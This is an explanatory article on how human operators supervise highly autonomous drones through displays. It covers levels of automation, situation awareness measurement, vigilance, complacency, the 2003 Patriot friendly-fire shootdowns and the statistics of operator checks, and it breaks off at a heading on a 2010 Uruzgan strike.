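# Human supervision of highly autonomous drones through virtual displays

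## How one person supervises an autonomous aircraft through a screen

An uninhabited air vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft with no person on board. An operator directs it from a van, a ship, an office or the cockpit of another aircraft, and perceives its surroundings only through displays such as a camera picture, a moving map and a list of warnings. The operator flies the simplest UAVs by hand from a distance. In more autonomous UAVs, software flies the aircraft and does a growing share of the searching and planning, while the operator sets goals, monitors progress and intervenes when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control.

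Much of the theory comes from undersea work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of vehicles that search for, handle and retrieve objects underwater. Some of this work was seriously dangerous for divers, and nobody could yet build a robot to do it alone, but a computer could carry out short stretches of it between human instructions. The person's job was to give those instructions and supervise the machine as it carried them out, and UAV operators now have a similar role.

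### From the joystick to the goal

A pilot using a conventional stick brings an aircraft over a chosen point by rolling it into a bank. The bank turns the aircraft to a new heading, which, corrected for wind and held long enough, brings it to the point. Williams (2007), in *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft*, treated each of these steps as a level at which a designer can give the pilot control. A pilot given control at the lowest level has to manage every level above it by continuously watching attitude, altitude and airspeed and correcting errors as they appear.

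A waypoint is a position, usually with an altitude and sometimes a time, that the operator marks on a map and the aircraft reaches by itself. Williams, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared 15 unmanned systems from nine manufacturers and found waypoint control in all of them. Where a system also let the pilot move the control surfaces directly, pilots used that mode only for takeoff and landing, and the industry was already automating those. The operator who sets waypoints still chooses the route, checks that the aircraft has accepted it and changes it when circumstances change. An operator who types in an altitude does not have to fly the aircraft up to it, but cannot choose how fast it climbs.

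An autonomous aircraft needs a human supervisor to handle changed circumstances. Duke University's *Experimental Overview* describes a study in which participants send a small UAV through a damaged reactor building to read a control panel. One group steers with two on-screen joysticks, and two groups set waypoints on a map. Participants then hear an explosion, and the UAV can no longer leave the way it came in. Those using waypoints don't have to steer, but they still have to find a new exit.

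An operator who assigns goals is even further from the controls. The operator might tell the system to search a valley and report any vehicles, and software then picks the waypoints, divides the ground among several aircraft and revises the plan as fuel runs down. Ernst and colleagues expect this to change the work of fighter pilots. Planning and managing the tasks of their escort UAVs would become a main function, and ordinary piloting would become a smaller part of the job. The operator's remaining work is mostly judgment. Draper and van Breda, introducing a 2012 NATO report on uninhabited vehicles, pointed out that when a vehicle can depart from its planned mission by itself, its supervisor has to judge quickly whether the departure was appropriate and how it affects the rest of the mission.

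Thomas Sheridan, the engineer behind much of this theory, divided the supervisor's work into five roles. The supervisor plans what the aircraft should do, "teaches" the plan to the computer by entering it, monitors the result, intervenes if the result is wrong, and learns from the experience for next time. Shortly before 2002, Olson and Wuennenberg applied these roles to UAVs in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*. Attitude and airspeed matter less to a supervisor than to a pilot flying by hand, because software controls them. The supervisor needs to know the automation's current mode, its goal and the limits it will observe.

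An operator may not be able to intervene by flying the aircraft by hand. Olson and Wuennenberg noted that Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance UAV, had only a limited manual mode. To change what such an aircraft was doing, the operator had to give its computer new instructions, and airline pilots had already reported that reprogramming a highly automated aircraft is often difficult.

### Virtual media

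The supervisor perceives and directs the distant aircraft through synthetic views, headsets, sound, touch cues, data links and decision software, which some researchers call virtual media. In a 2006 paper for NATO, Robert Taylor reported that these media are divided into virtual presence, virtual cognition and virtual communication.

Virtual presence gives the operator some sense of being where the aircraft is, for example through a headset that turns the UAV's camera as the operator's head turns. Virtual cognition supports or takes over part of the thinking, as when a program ranks three routes home based on fuel, weather and known threats. Virtual communication connects people and machines that are apart. The simplest UAV example is the link that sends an alert from the aircraft to the operator and sends the operator's reply back.

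The division is useful because a system can be good at one of these and poor at another. An operator can't learn why the software chose the northern route from a sharp, wide picture from the aircraft's nose. More information on the screens doesn't always help, either. Olson and Wuennenberg described a "keyhole" effect, familiar from automated airliners, in which most of the information is hidden in menus and the operator has to know what to look for and where.

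### Who decides: levels and stages of automation

Suppose one operator supervises four patrol aircraft, each flying its own search pattern and running software that labels objects in the camera picture. One aircraft's software labels a vehicle a possible target, and an alert appears on the operator's screen with a cropped image, a position and a request for approval. The other three aircraft keep patrolling and will produce alerts of their own. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested a similar arrangement in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, where single operators managed four highly autonomous UAVs in simulation.

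How much the software has already decided by the time the alert appears depends on the design. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report included a scale of ten levels of automation for describing such designs. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworded it in 2000, and most researchers now use something like their version:

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
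| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

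The request for approval in the patrol example belongs at level 5. Aviation researchers call this management by consent, a term from Charles Billings, who studied automation in aircraft. The machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under management by exception, which is level 6, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. The boundary is a little blurred in practice. Olson and Wuennenberg's example of management by exception is a UAV that starts a manoeuvre to avoid a collision and lets the operator countermand it afterwards, which looks more like level 7. The original wording of level 6 also gave the person more time, since they were to be told of the action in plenty of time to stop it.

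The difference between management by consent and management by exception matters most when the operator does nothing. If a second aircraft loses its camera and the operator spends a minute on the fault, a system managed by consent takes no action on the labelled vehicle. Under management by exception, the time to object runs out during that minute, and the operator's silence counts as agreement. Olson and Wuennenberg thought management by exception might be more demanding for operators, who have to recognise what the system is doing and why, and then find a way to stop it, without being prompted for a decision. In a simulation by Mitchell and colleagues, management by exception gave the best results on several measures but also more strikes on friendly targets.

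A single number for the level of automation can mislead, though, because a machine may do much of one part of a task and very little of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. In the patrol example, the software does nearly all of the first two stages, since it aims the camera and labels a patch of pixels a "possible target". The operator comes in only at the choice, and the action doesn't begin until the operator answers.

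So a system that looks like a moderate level 5 when the operator makes a choice may be close to full automation in the two stages before it. The operator who approves the target is approving a conclusion drawn from evidence that another person or a machine selected. Mary Cummings, one of the engineers who ran the four-UAV simulation, told a meeting of the National Academies that she found levels of automation "a very frustrating topic" and cautioned against concentrating on the numbers. The scale works well enough as a vocabulary, but it omits most of what is needed to measure a person's control, starting with what the person is thinking.

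### What the operator knows, and how to find out

Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, the most widely used, distinguishes three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, stress that it means knowing only what bears on the task at hand.

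For the operator with four aircraft, perception means noticing the alert, the vehicle's position and the fuel state of the aircraft that sent it. Understanding means realizing, for example, that the camera was looking almost straight down, so the vehicle's label is based on little more than its outline. Anticipation means seeing that the vehicle will reach a village in four minutes and that the aircraft has to turn for home in three. An operator can perceive the details without understanding them, and someone watching from across the room would not notice.

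Researchers commonly measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. While the operator works through a simulated mission, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment and hides or blanks the displays. The experimenter then asks questions that cover the three levels of situation awareness, such as which aircraft has the least fuel, why the second one has left its pattern, and which will reach the edge of its area first. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's record. Someone has to work out beforehand which facts the job requires, usually by interviewing experienced operators. This takes a lot of effort, but a careless list of questions would produce a precise score that doesn't measure the awareness the job requires.

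Freezing a task might change how people perform it. Endsley, in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, ran two studies on the validity and intrusiveness of the technique and concluded that the interruptions did not disturb normal performance. However, the technique can't be used on a real patrol, which can't be frozen. To avoid freezing the task, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded brain activity while people worked, using scalp electrodes in 29 participants and light-based sensing of blood flow in 24. In another method, the Situation Present Assessment Method, the simulation keeps running. Operators are told that a question is waiting, accept it when they have a quiet moment, and are timed on how long they take to answer correctly.

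Asking operators how aware they felt is much easier, and testers of military equipment often do it, but Green and colleagues advise against relying on it where awareness is critical. One popular self-rating scale predicts mission performance only weakly and does not predict scores on factual questions, perhaps because people who have missed something do not usually know that they missed it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, covers 38 measurement tools and reports the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, which uses the freeze technique, along with concerns about how practical it is to use.

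Good situation awareness does not guarantee a good decision. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pools 87 studies and finds a moderate association between awareness and task performance. An operator may understand the situation perfectly but lack the time or authority to act on it.

Experimenters also nearly always report workload, the share of a person's mental and physical capacity that a task takes up. They usually measure it by having people rate the demands of the task afterwards, though some add a small second task and measure how much performance on it drops. Automation does not reliably lower workload. Williams cites a comparison of airline crews who had to change their flight plan in a simulated abnormal situation, some in the older DC-9 and some in the more automated MD-88. All the crews finished safely, but the MD-88 crews took longer, talked twice as much during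 the abnormal period and reported significantly higher workload. The DC-9 crews switched easily to flying by hand, while the MD-88 crews had more ways to make the change, each requiring more complicated entries.

### The approval

If the operator presses the approve button six seconds after the alert arrives, the log will record the same event whether the operator studied the image and knew of no friendly vehicles in the area, trusted the label because the last thirty labels had been right, or wanted the alert off the screen because another aircraft was low on fuel. All three count as consent at level 5.

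Olson and Wuennenberg, following Billings, asked for informed consent, meaning that the design must give the operator enough information and time to judge whether the proposed action is suitable. They added that research had found this hard to provide under time pressure. Taylor went further and wanted the supervisor to add something to the machine's judgment. Governments now argue over a related standard for the use of force, meaningful human control. Each standard raises the same practical question for the person with four aircraft and one alert, which is when their approval is a real decision.

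## Why people supervise reliable machines badly: from radar watches in 1948 to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An operator whose software has labelled the last thirty vehicles correctly has good reason to expect the next label to be correct. Psychologists were studying how such expectations affect attention long before anyone supervised a UAV. They found that people are bad at watching for rare events and tend to watch a machine less closely once it has proved reliable. When they have to intervene, they may have lost track of what the machine was doing and be out of practice at doing the task themselves.

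### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for the small blips that indicated German submarines. The observers were well trained and motivated, but the National Academies book *Workload Transition* recounts that they missed more of the blips the longer a watch lasted, and submarines passed undetected. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

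Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task, the Clock Test, and published his results in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank dial, one small step every second. Twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals of between 45 seconds and ten minutes, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the person watching had to press a key. Only about one movement in 150 required a response. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, and between 26% and 28% in each of the remaining half hours.

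Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about its causes. People may become less able to notice the signal. They may also learn how rare it is and become more reluctant to report one when they are unsure. Either effect would make a person supervising reliable software more likely to miss its mistakes.

Supervising a UAV is less monotonous than the Clock Test because the supervisor has several displays, some routine work and audible alarms. Long missions can still be dull enough that researchers study operator boredom. But Mackworth's watchers had 24 signals an hour to keep them alert, while a UAV operator may wait weeks for the software to make a serious mistake.

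### The ironies of automation

Automating more of the work and keeping a person in reserve can make the problem worse. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mostly with industrial plants but includes examples from aircraft.

Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. But designers make mistakes too, and those mistakes cause trouble in operation. The designers also leave the operator with every task they could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit a person or to fit together. The tasks are mostly to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

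Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots and corrects, then can't easily tell whether the original fault or their own handling is making the output swing. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they forget classroom teaching that they don't practice.

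The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Something has already gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill and less to do than usual, but automation has provided roughly the opposite.

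Bainbridge thought monitoring might be worse, although it looks easier. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for problems, and someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings at intervals doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

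Bainbridge called monitoring a computer "an impossible task" when engineers installed it because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person. The operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why anyone should prefer it when the operator and the computer disagree.

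That conclusion applies to decisions for which someone can write down complete rules, such as a UAV's fuel calculation. It applies less well to the label "possible target", where the operator has most to contribute because they may have information about the place or the people in it that the software lacks.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If ice builds up on the wing of one of the four patrol aircraft, the autopilot can raise the nose and add power to hold altitude. A pilot flying by hand would notice that staying level took more and more power. The supervisor sees an aircraft at the right height on the right route, until the autopilot has no more power to add and the aircraft begins to sink. The supervisor may then have less than a minute to turn from the other three aircraft, work out what has happened and remember a procedure last practised in training. Bainbridge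 wanted automatic systems to detect unusual movements like these and to fail obviously.

Most of Bainbridge's other remedies were expensive. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. If a failure leaves only seconds to react, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system. If a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. The most successful systems rarely need anyone to step in, so they may need the largest investment in training.

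She also worried that later operators would lack the manual skills the new systems depended on. Many supervisors in 1983 had those skills because they had once run their plants by hand. A drone operator who has only ever set waypoints has likewise never learned to fly manually.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's argument to her own profession. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, use training, procedures, design and automation to control the variability of human performance, which they tend to treat as a liability. The paper argues that few of these measures would work if people didn't vary what they do to fit the situation. Bainbridge had made part of this point, remarking that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

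### Complacency and the arithmetic of trust

Ten years after Bainbridge's paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) showed how quickly people stop watching a machine closely. In the experiment, 40 people worked through a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

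After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while people whose routine varied in reliability caught about four fifths. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel management tasks and left only the monitoring, people caught failures very well however reliable the routine was.

That last result makes "complacency" look less like a moral failing. People who had other work to do moved their attention to it, which is often sensible when attention is limited, and an operator with four aircraft has to do the same. The experiment also somewhat weakens the common claim that high reliability causes complacency, because the difference between the groups depended on whether reliability changed, and people became complacent even when the machine was consistently mediocre.

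High reliability should still make people worse at supervising. Suppose an operator receives 100 labels in a shift and an early version of the software gets ten of them wrong. By checking, the operator finds errors several times a day, learns what a wrong label looks like, and might catch eight of the ten. An improved version then makes one error in every ten shifts. The operator now has to check a thousand labels to find one mistake, while three other aircraft need attention, so the operator checks less and catches perhaps three errors in ten.

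With these invented figures, about one error gets through every 14 shifts, down from two per shift. But each error now has a 70% chance of getting past the operator, up from 20%. Both facts matter, and people who argue about automation often mention only one. An engineer who assumed that the operator would still catch 80% of errors would expect less than a third of the errors that actually get through.

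Automation bias, a closely related problem, is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. An operator may miss a vehicle because the software raised no alert, or approve a wrong label even though the picture on the screen plainly contradicts it.

In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries relied on AI in a national security scenario. Participants had to identify aircraft, and some had advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey with no lives at stake, so the size of the effect may be different for military operators. If the pattern still holds, a short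 introductory course could leave operators more likely to over-rely on AI than if they had no course.

### Out of the loop

People can lose track of a task even when they are paying attention. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that makes recommendations by applying stored rules. The help ranged from none to full automation. Then the system failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

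People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after it failed, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. They still knew the basic facts but had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to a shift from active to passive processing, since reading a conclusion takes less mental work than reaching one. People lost less situation awareness when they kept some part in the decision.

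Researchers describe a supervisor in this state as "out of the loop." The operator with four aircraft may know how much fuel each one has but not why the second has turned north.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented case of these problems in combat comes from Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its crews usually have less time than a UAV operator would, but their position is similar in other ways. They see the sky as symbols on a screen, software classifies each object, and a person has to approve an attack or stop one. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence systems, discusses the Patriot cases alongside the shootdowns of three airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

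John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for much of the time since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode (management by consent), Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode (management by exception), it fires unless an operator stops it.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, far more crowded airspace, where friendly aircraft are much easier to mistake for threats. When the US Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews needed it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for people to take part in every step.

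The Army came home very pleased with the Patriot. Over the following years it used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble but could not persuade anyone to act on it. Twelve years later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

#### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), it had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery detected it. The battery crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply. They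 had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had shot down an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives a longer interval of three minutes between the software's classification and the aircraft's destruction, but some of that time would have passed before the crew had to decide whether to fire, and some while the interceptor was in flight. The British board of inquiry thought a short delay in firing would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

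The crew had followed the rules of engagement, and most of the causes lay outside their cabin. Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles using criteria broad enough to cover types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. The board thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit and had no wide view of the air traffic. One set of friendly identification codes had not been loaded. The return procedures did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

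The Ministry of Defence listed eight contributory factors, including firing doctrine and training. The Army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms. The American military's public explanation was narrower. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) attributes the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and reports that investigators found no negligence by the crew. A working transponder would have prevented the attack, as the British board agreed, but its failure doesn't explain why the software classified an aircraft in an ordinary descent as a missile.

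#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a person to take a second look before Patriot fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. This arrangement failed on 2 April near Karbala in central Iraq, and a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had led the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that crews should prepare to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The interceptor searched for the reported missile and found the F/A-18 instead. Commanders had tried to turn management by exception into management by consent, but the order that counted as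 consent came from a director who did not know, or did not remember, that it would let the system fire.

US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an incoming missile. Each station's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered two missiles fired. Central Command's published summary did not explain why they had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. Hawley does explain it, and the Army had asked his laboratory to study the human side of the shootdowns, but he was writing 14 years after the event. If Central Command was right, the crews treated agreement among the three stations as confirmation, although all three had made the same mistake.

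Accounts of what happened to the people involved also seem to conflict. Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment he considered unfair hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both may be true if a senior officer rejected the board's recommendation.

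#### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and succeeded against eight and probably the ninth. The trouble was that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, and the board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1.

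At that ratio, a system that mistook one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile would have produced about as many false threats as real ones. A crew who saw a threat symbol and knew nothing else should have assumed it was about as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. But the Army had trained crews to trust the software, and the operating procedure was largely automatic. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the board found it a poor match for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

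The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and improving both the identification equipment and the links between air defence systems. The identification equipment had performed very poorly, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, even though training exercises had revealed the same weakness many times.

Hawley is more doubtful about what extra human control can achieve. The general who asked for his laboratory's help had described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doesn't think anyone can stay alert under those conditions. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for such a job. He would still use a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people making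 each decision themselves.

He does think the Army could have prepared its crews much better. It taught set drills and tested crews on them, which left the crews nearly as rigid as the software when something unfamiliar appeared. Training now includes cases like those of 2003 and teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But when he wrote, training hadn't become much longer, and the Army's personnel system still moved people on before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

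After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force took the decision to fire away from the crews. Patriot units could fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles at it.

### Does the trade-off hold outside the laboratory?

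Patriot worked very well against the threat it was built for but failed badly in another situation. Many researchers see this as a general trade-off. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, where a higher degree meant a higher level of automation, automation of a later stage of the task, or both. As the degree of automation rose, people and machines together did better in routine work but worse when the automation broke down and people had to work by hand.

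Onnasch and colleagues measured these trends with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a breakdown and −0.29 for situation awareness. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm seemed most likely once automation began to select actions as well as analyse information. In the patrol example, that is the difference between labelling a vehicle and recommending what to do about it.

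The evidence for the benefit is stronger than for the harm. Only about half of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, individual results varied widely, and the finding on situation awareness was barely statistically significant. Slides hosted by NASA describe the trade-off with fewer caveats and add that designers can reduce the harm by making the automation more transparent.

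Endsley gave the idea its most general form in 2017 and called it the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and take over successfully. The claim about reliability goes beyond the pooled experiments, which varied how much the automation did but not how often it was right.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the trade-off applies to real work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they traced their "disillusionment" to a series of studies connected with the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the prediction with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, and the trade-off did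 not appear.

In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. If so, researchers can't use results from simple laboratory tasks to predict what will happen in a control room, and would do better to study complex work closely and draw their principles from it.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accepted that the degree of automation had made no difference in the nuclear study but denied that the study had properly tested the trade-off. Endsley also rejected the criticism, citing flaws in the study's method and reasoning. Simulator studies with professional crews tend to be small because they are expensive, and small studies can easily miss an effect of moderate size. Most participants in the laboratory experiments were novices, who had no professional skill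 to lose and no colleagues to warn them. The trade-off is fairly well supported for people like that, but its size for trained operators is still unknown. The Patriot shootdowns can't settle the question, because there is no comparable case of the same war fought with less automation.

Research on cars is similarly unsettled. Earlier studies of drivers supervising partly automated cars disagreed about whether drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, and about whether their workload differed from that of manual driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025) therefore pooled studies in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

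In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson took a more promising approach and examined several airline accidents in detail. They found that "automation failure" is much messier in practice than in most experiments, where the automation typically works until it breaks down. The Tornado case supports this finding. Patriot's software applied its criteria correctly when it classified the aircraft as a missile, so the crew had no failure to detect unless they already had some reason to doubt the criteria.

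## What a supervisor must add to the machine's judgment, 2005 to today

The crew that shot down the Tornado could have caught the software's mistake only with information the software lacked, such as which anti-radiation missiles Iraq owned. Taylor made the same point about UAVs in general in his 2006 paper. An operator who adds no such information approves the software's decisions only as a formality.

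### Taylor's argument

Automatic target recognition software labels possible targets using criteria that people set before the mission, such as vehicle length, engine heat and turret outline. Suppose the software labels a vehicle, and the operator checks the label against the same criteria, using the same picture. The vehicle is the right length, its engine is hot and it seems to have a turret, so the operator approves.

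Taylor considered this kind of approval uncritical. The operator has only repeated the machine's test, probably less accurately. He thought operators add value only when they use knowledge and context that the UAV lacks. An operator might know, for example, that an allied unit in the next valley drives the same model of vehicle.

The operator therefore needs evidence that did not come from the recogniser. They must also know the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how force may be used, because these can forbid an attack on a vehicle that the software has identified correctly, for example when it is parked beside a clinic. They need tactical knowledge, such as their own side's aims and the enemy's usual behaviour. None of this helps unless they have time to think and the power to refuse. They must also keep their judgment in practice, for the reasons Bainbridge gave, and be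 accountable for the result.

Taylor's test may be slightly too strict. People and software make different mistakes even when given the same picture, so an operator with no outside knowledge might still notice that a "tank" is a bus. But this operator helps for much the same reason as one with outside knowledge: both can be right when the machine is wrong.

Taylor also reported that the Royal Air Force needed 44 personnel for one Predator orbit, a single patrol station that aircraft take turns to occupy. Staffing on that scale makes it attractive to have one operator supervise several aircraft. But a person supervising four aircraft alone may not have the colleagues a Predator pilot could consult in 2006.

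### The arithmetic of a second opinion

An invented example shows the value of independent evidence. A patrol passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are valid targets. The recogniser flags 90 of the valid targets and 90 of the other 900 vehicles. Although it wrongly flags only 10% of the non-targets, half of its 180 flags are wrong because non-targets outnumber targets nine to one.

An operator who sees only the label can't improve on the machine's judgment, because they can't tell valid flags from invalid ones. If they approve every flag, half of their approvals are wrong. If they reject some out of unease, they reject valid and invalid flags in about equal numbers, so about half of the remaining approvals are still wrong.

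Suppose the operator also has a report from troops on the ground and can use it to confirm 90% of the valid flags and reject 80% of the invalid ones. The operator then approves 81 valid targets and 18 other vehicles, so about 18% of the approvals are wrong. The operator also rejects nine valid targets, in addition to the ten the recogniser missed.

The same calculation is easier to follow as odds. Before any flag, the odds that a vehicle is a valid target are 1 to 9. The recogniser flags 90% of valid targets and 10% of other vehicles, so a flag multiplies the odds by nine and makes them even. The operator confirms 90% of valid flags and 20% of invalid ones, so a confirmation multiplies the odds by 4.5. The result is 4.5 to 1, or 81 to 18.

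The second multiplication is legitimate only if the vehicles that fool the recogniser are no more likely than other vehicles to fool the operator. Often they are more likely to. A lorry carrying long pipes can look like a missile launcher to software and to a person, especially when both depend on one camera. Suppose that some of the 90 invalid flags have a cause that always fools the operator too, and that the operator still catches 80% of the rest:

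| Invalid flags that also fool the operator | Valid targets approved | Other vehicles approved | Approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 18 | 18% |
| A quarter | 81 | 36 | 31% |
| Half | 81 | 54 | 40% |
| All | 81 | 90 | 53% |

In the last row, the results are slightly worse with the operator than without one, because the operator rejects nine valid targets and catches no mistakes. An auditor might still take the 171 approvals and nine refusals in the log as evidence of scrutiny.

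The rarity of real targets matters as much as the quality of the check. If only ten of the 1,000 vehicles were valid targets, the same recogniser would flag nine of them and 99 others. The same operator, with fully independent evidence, would approve about eight valid targets and 20 other vehicles, so 71% of the approvals would be wrong. A check that works well against an armoured column could therefore work poorly over a city, where few vehicles are valid targets.

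Operators can also lose their independence after the evidence reaches them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe how a machine's output anchors the person who reviews it. A judge who has seen a high predicted risk of reoffending is more likely to rate the risk as high, partly because people notice the facts that fit the prediction. Making reviewers think about the case for a while before they decide seems to help somewhat, although people like such systems less. Another remedy is to withhold the output until reviewers have made up their own minds.

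The second remedy is hard to apply to UAVs. Even if the operator first sees a picture without its label, they already know the software found something suspicious in it, because the software chose it from many hours of video. Forming a separate opinion also takes time, and the operator with four aircraft has little.

### What live video added at Uruzgan and Kabul

Live video seems likely to provide context, since a drone can circle for hours while people study the ground below. Official investigations of two American strikes in Afghanistan give some idea of how well this works. In both cases, people identified the targets themselves, with no target-recognition software to mislead them.

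#### Uruzgan, 2010

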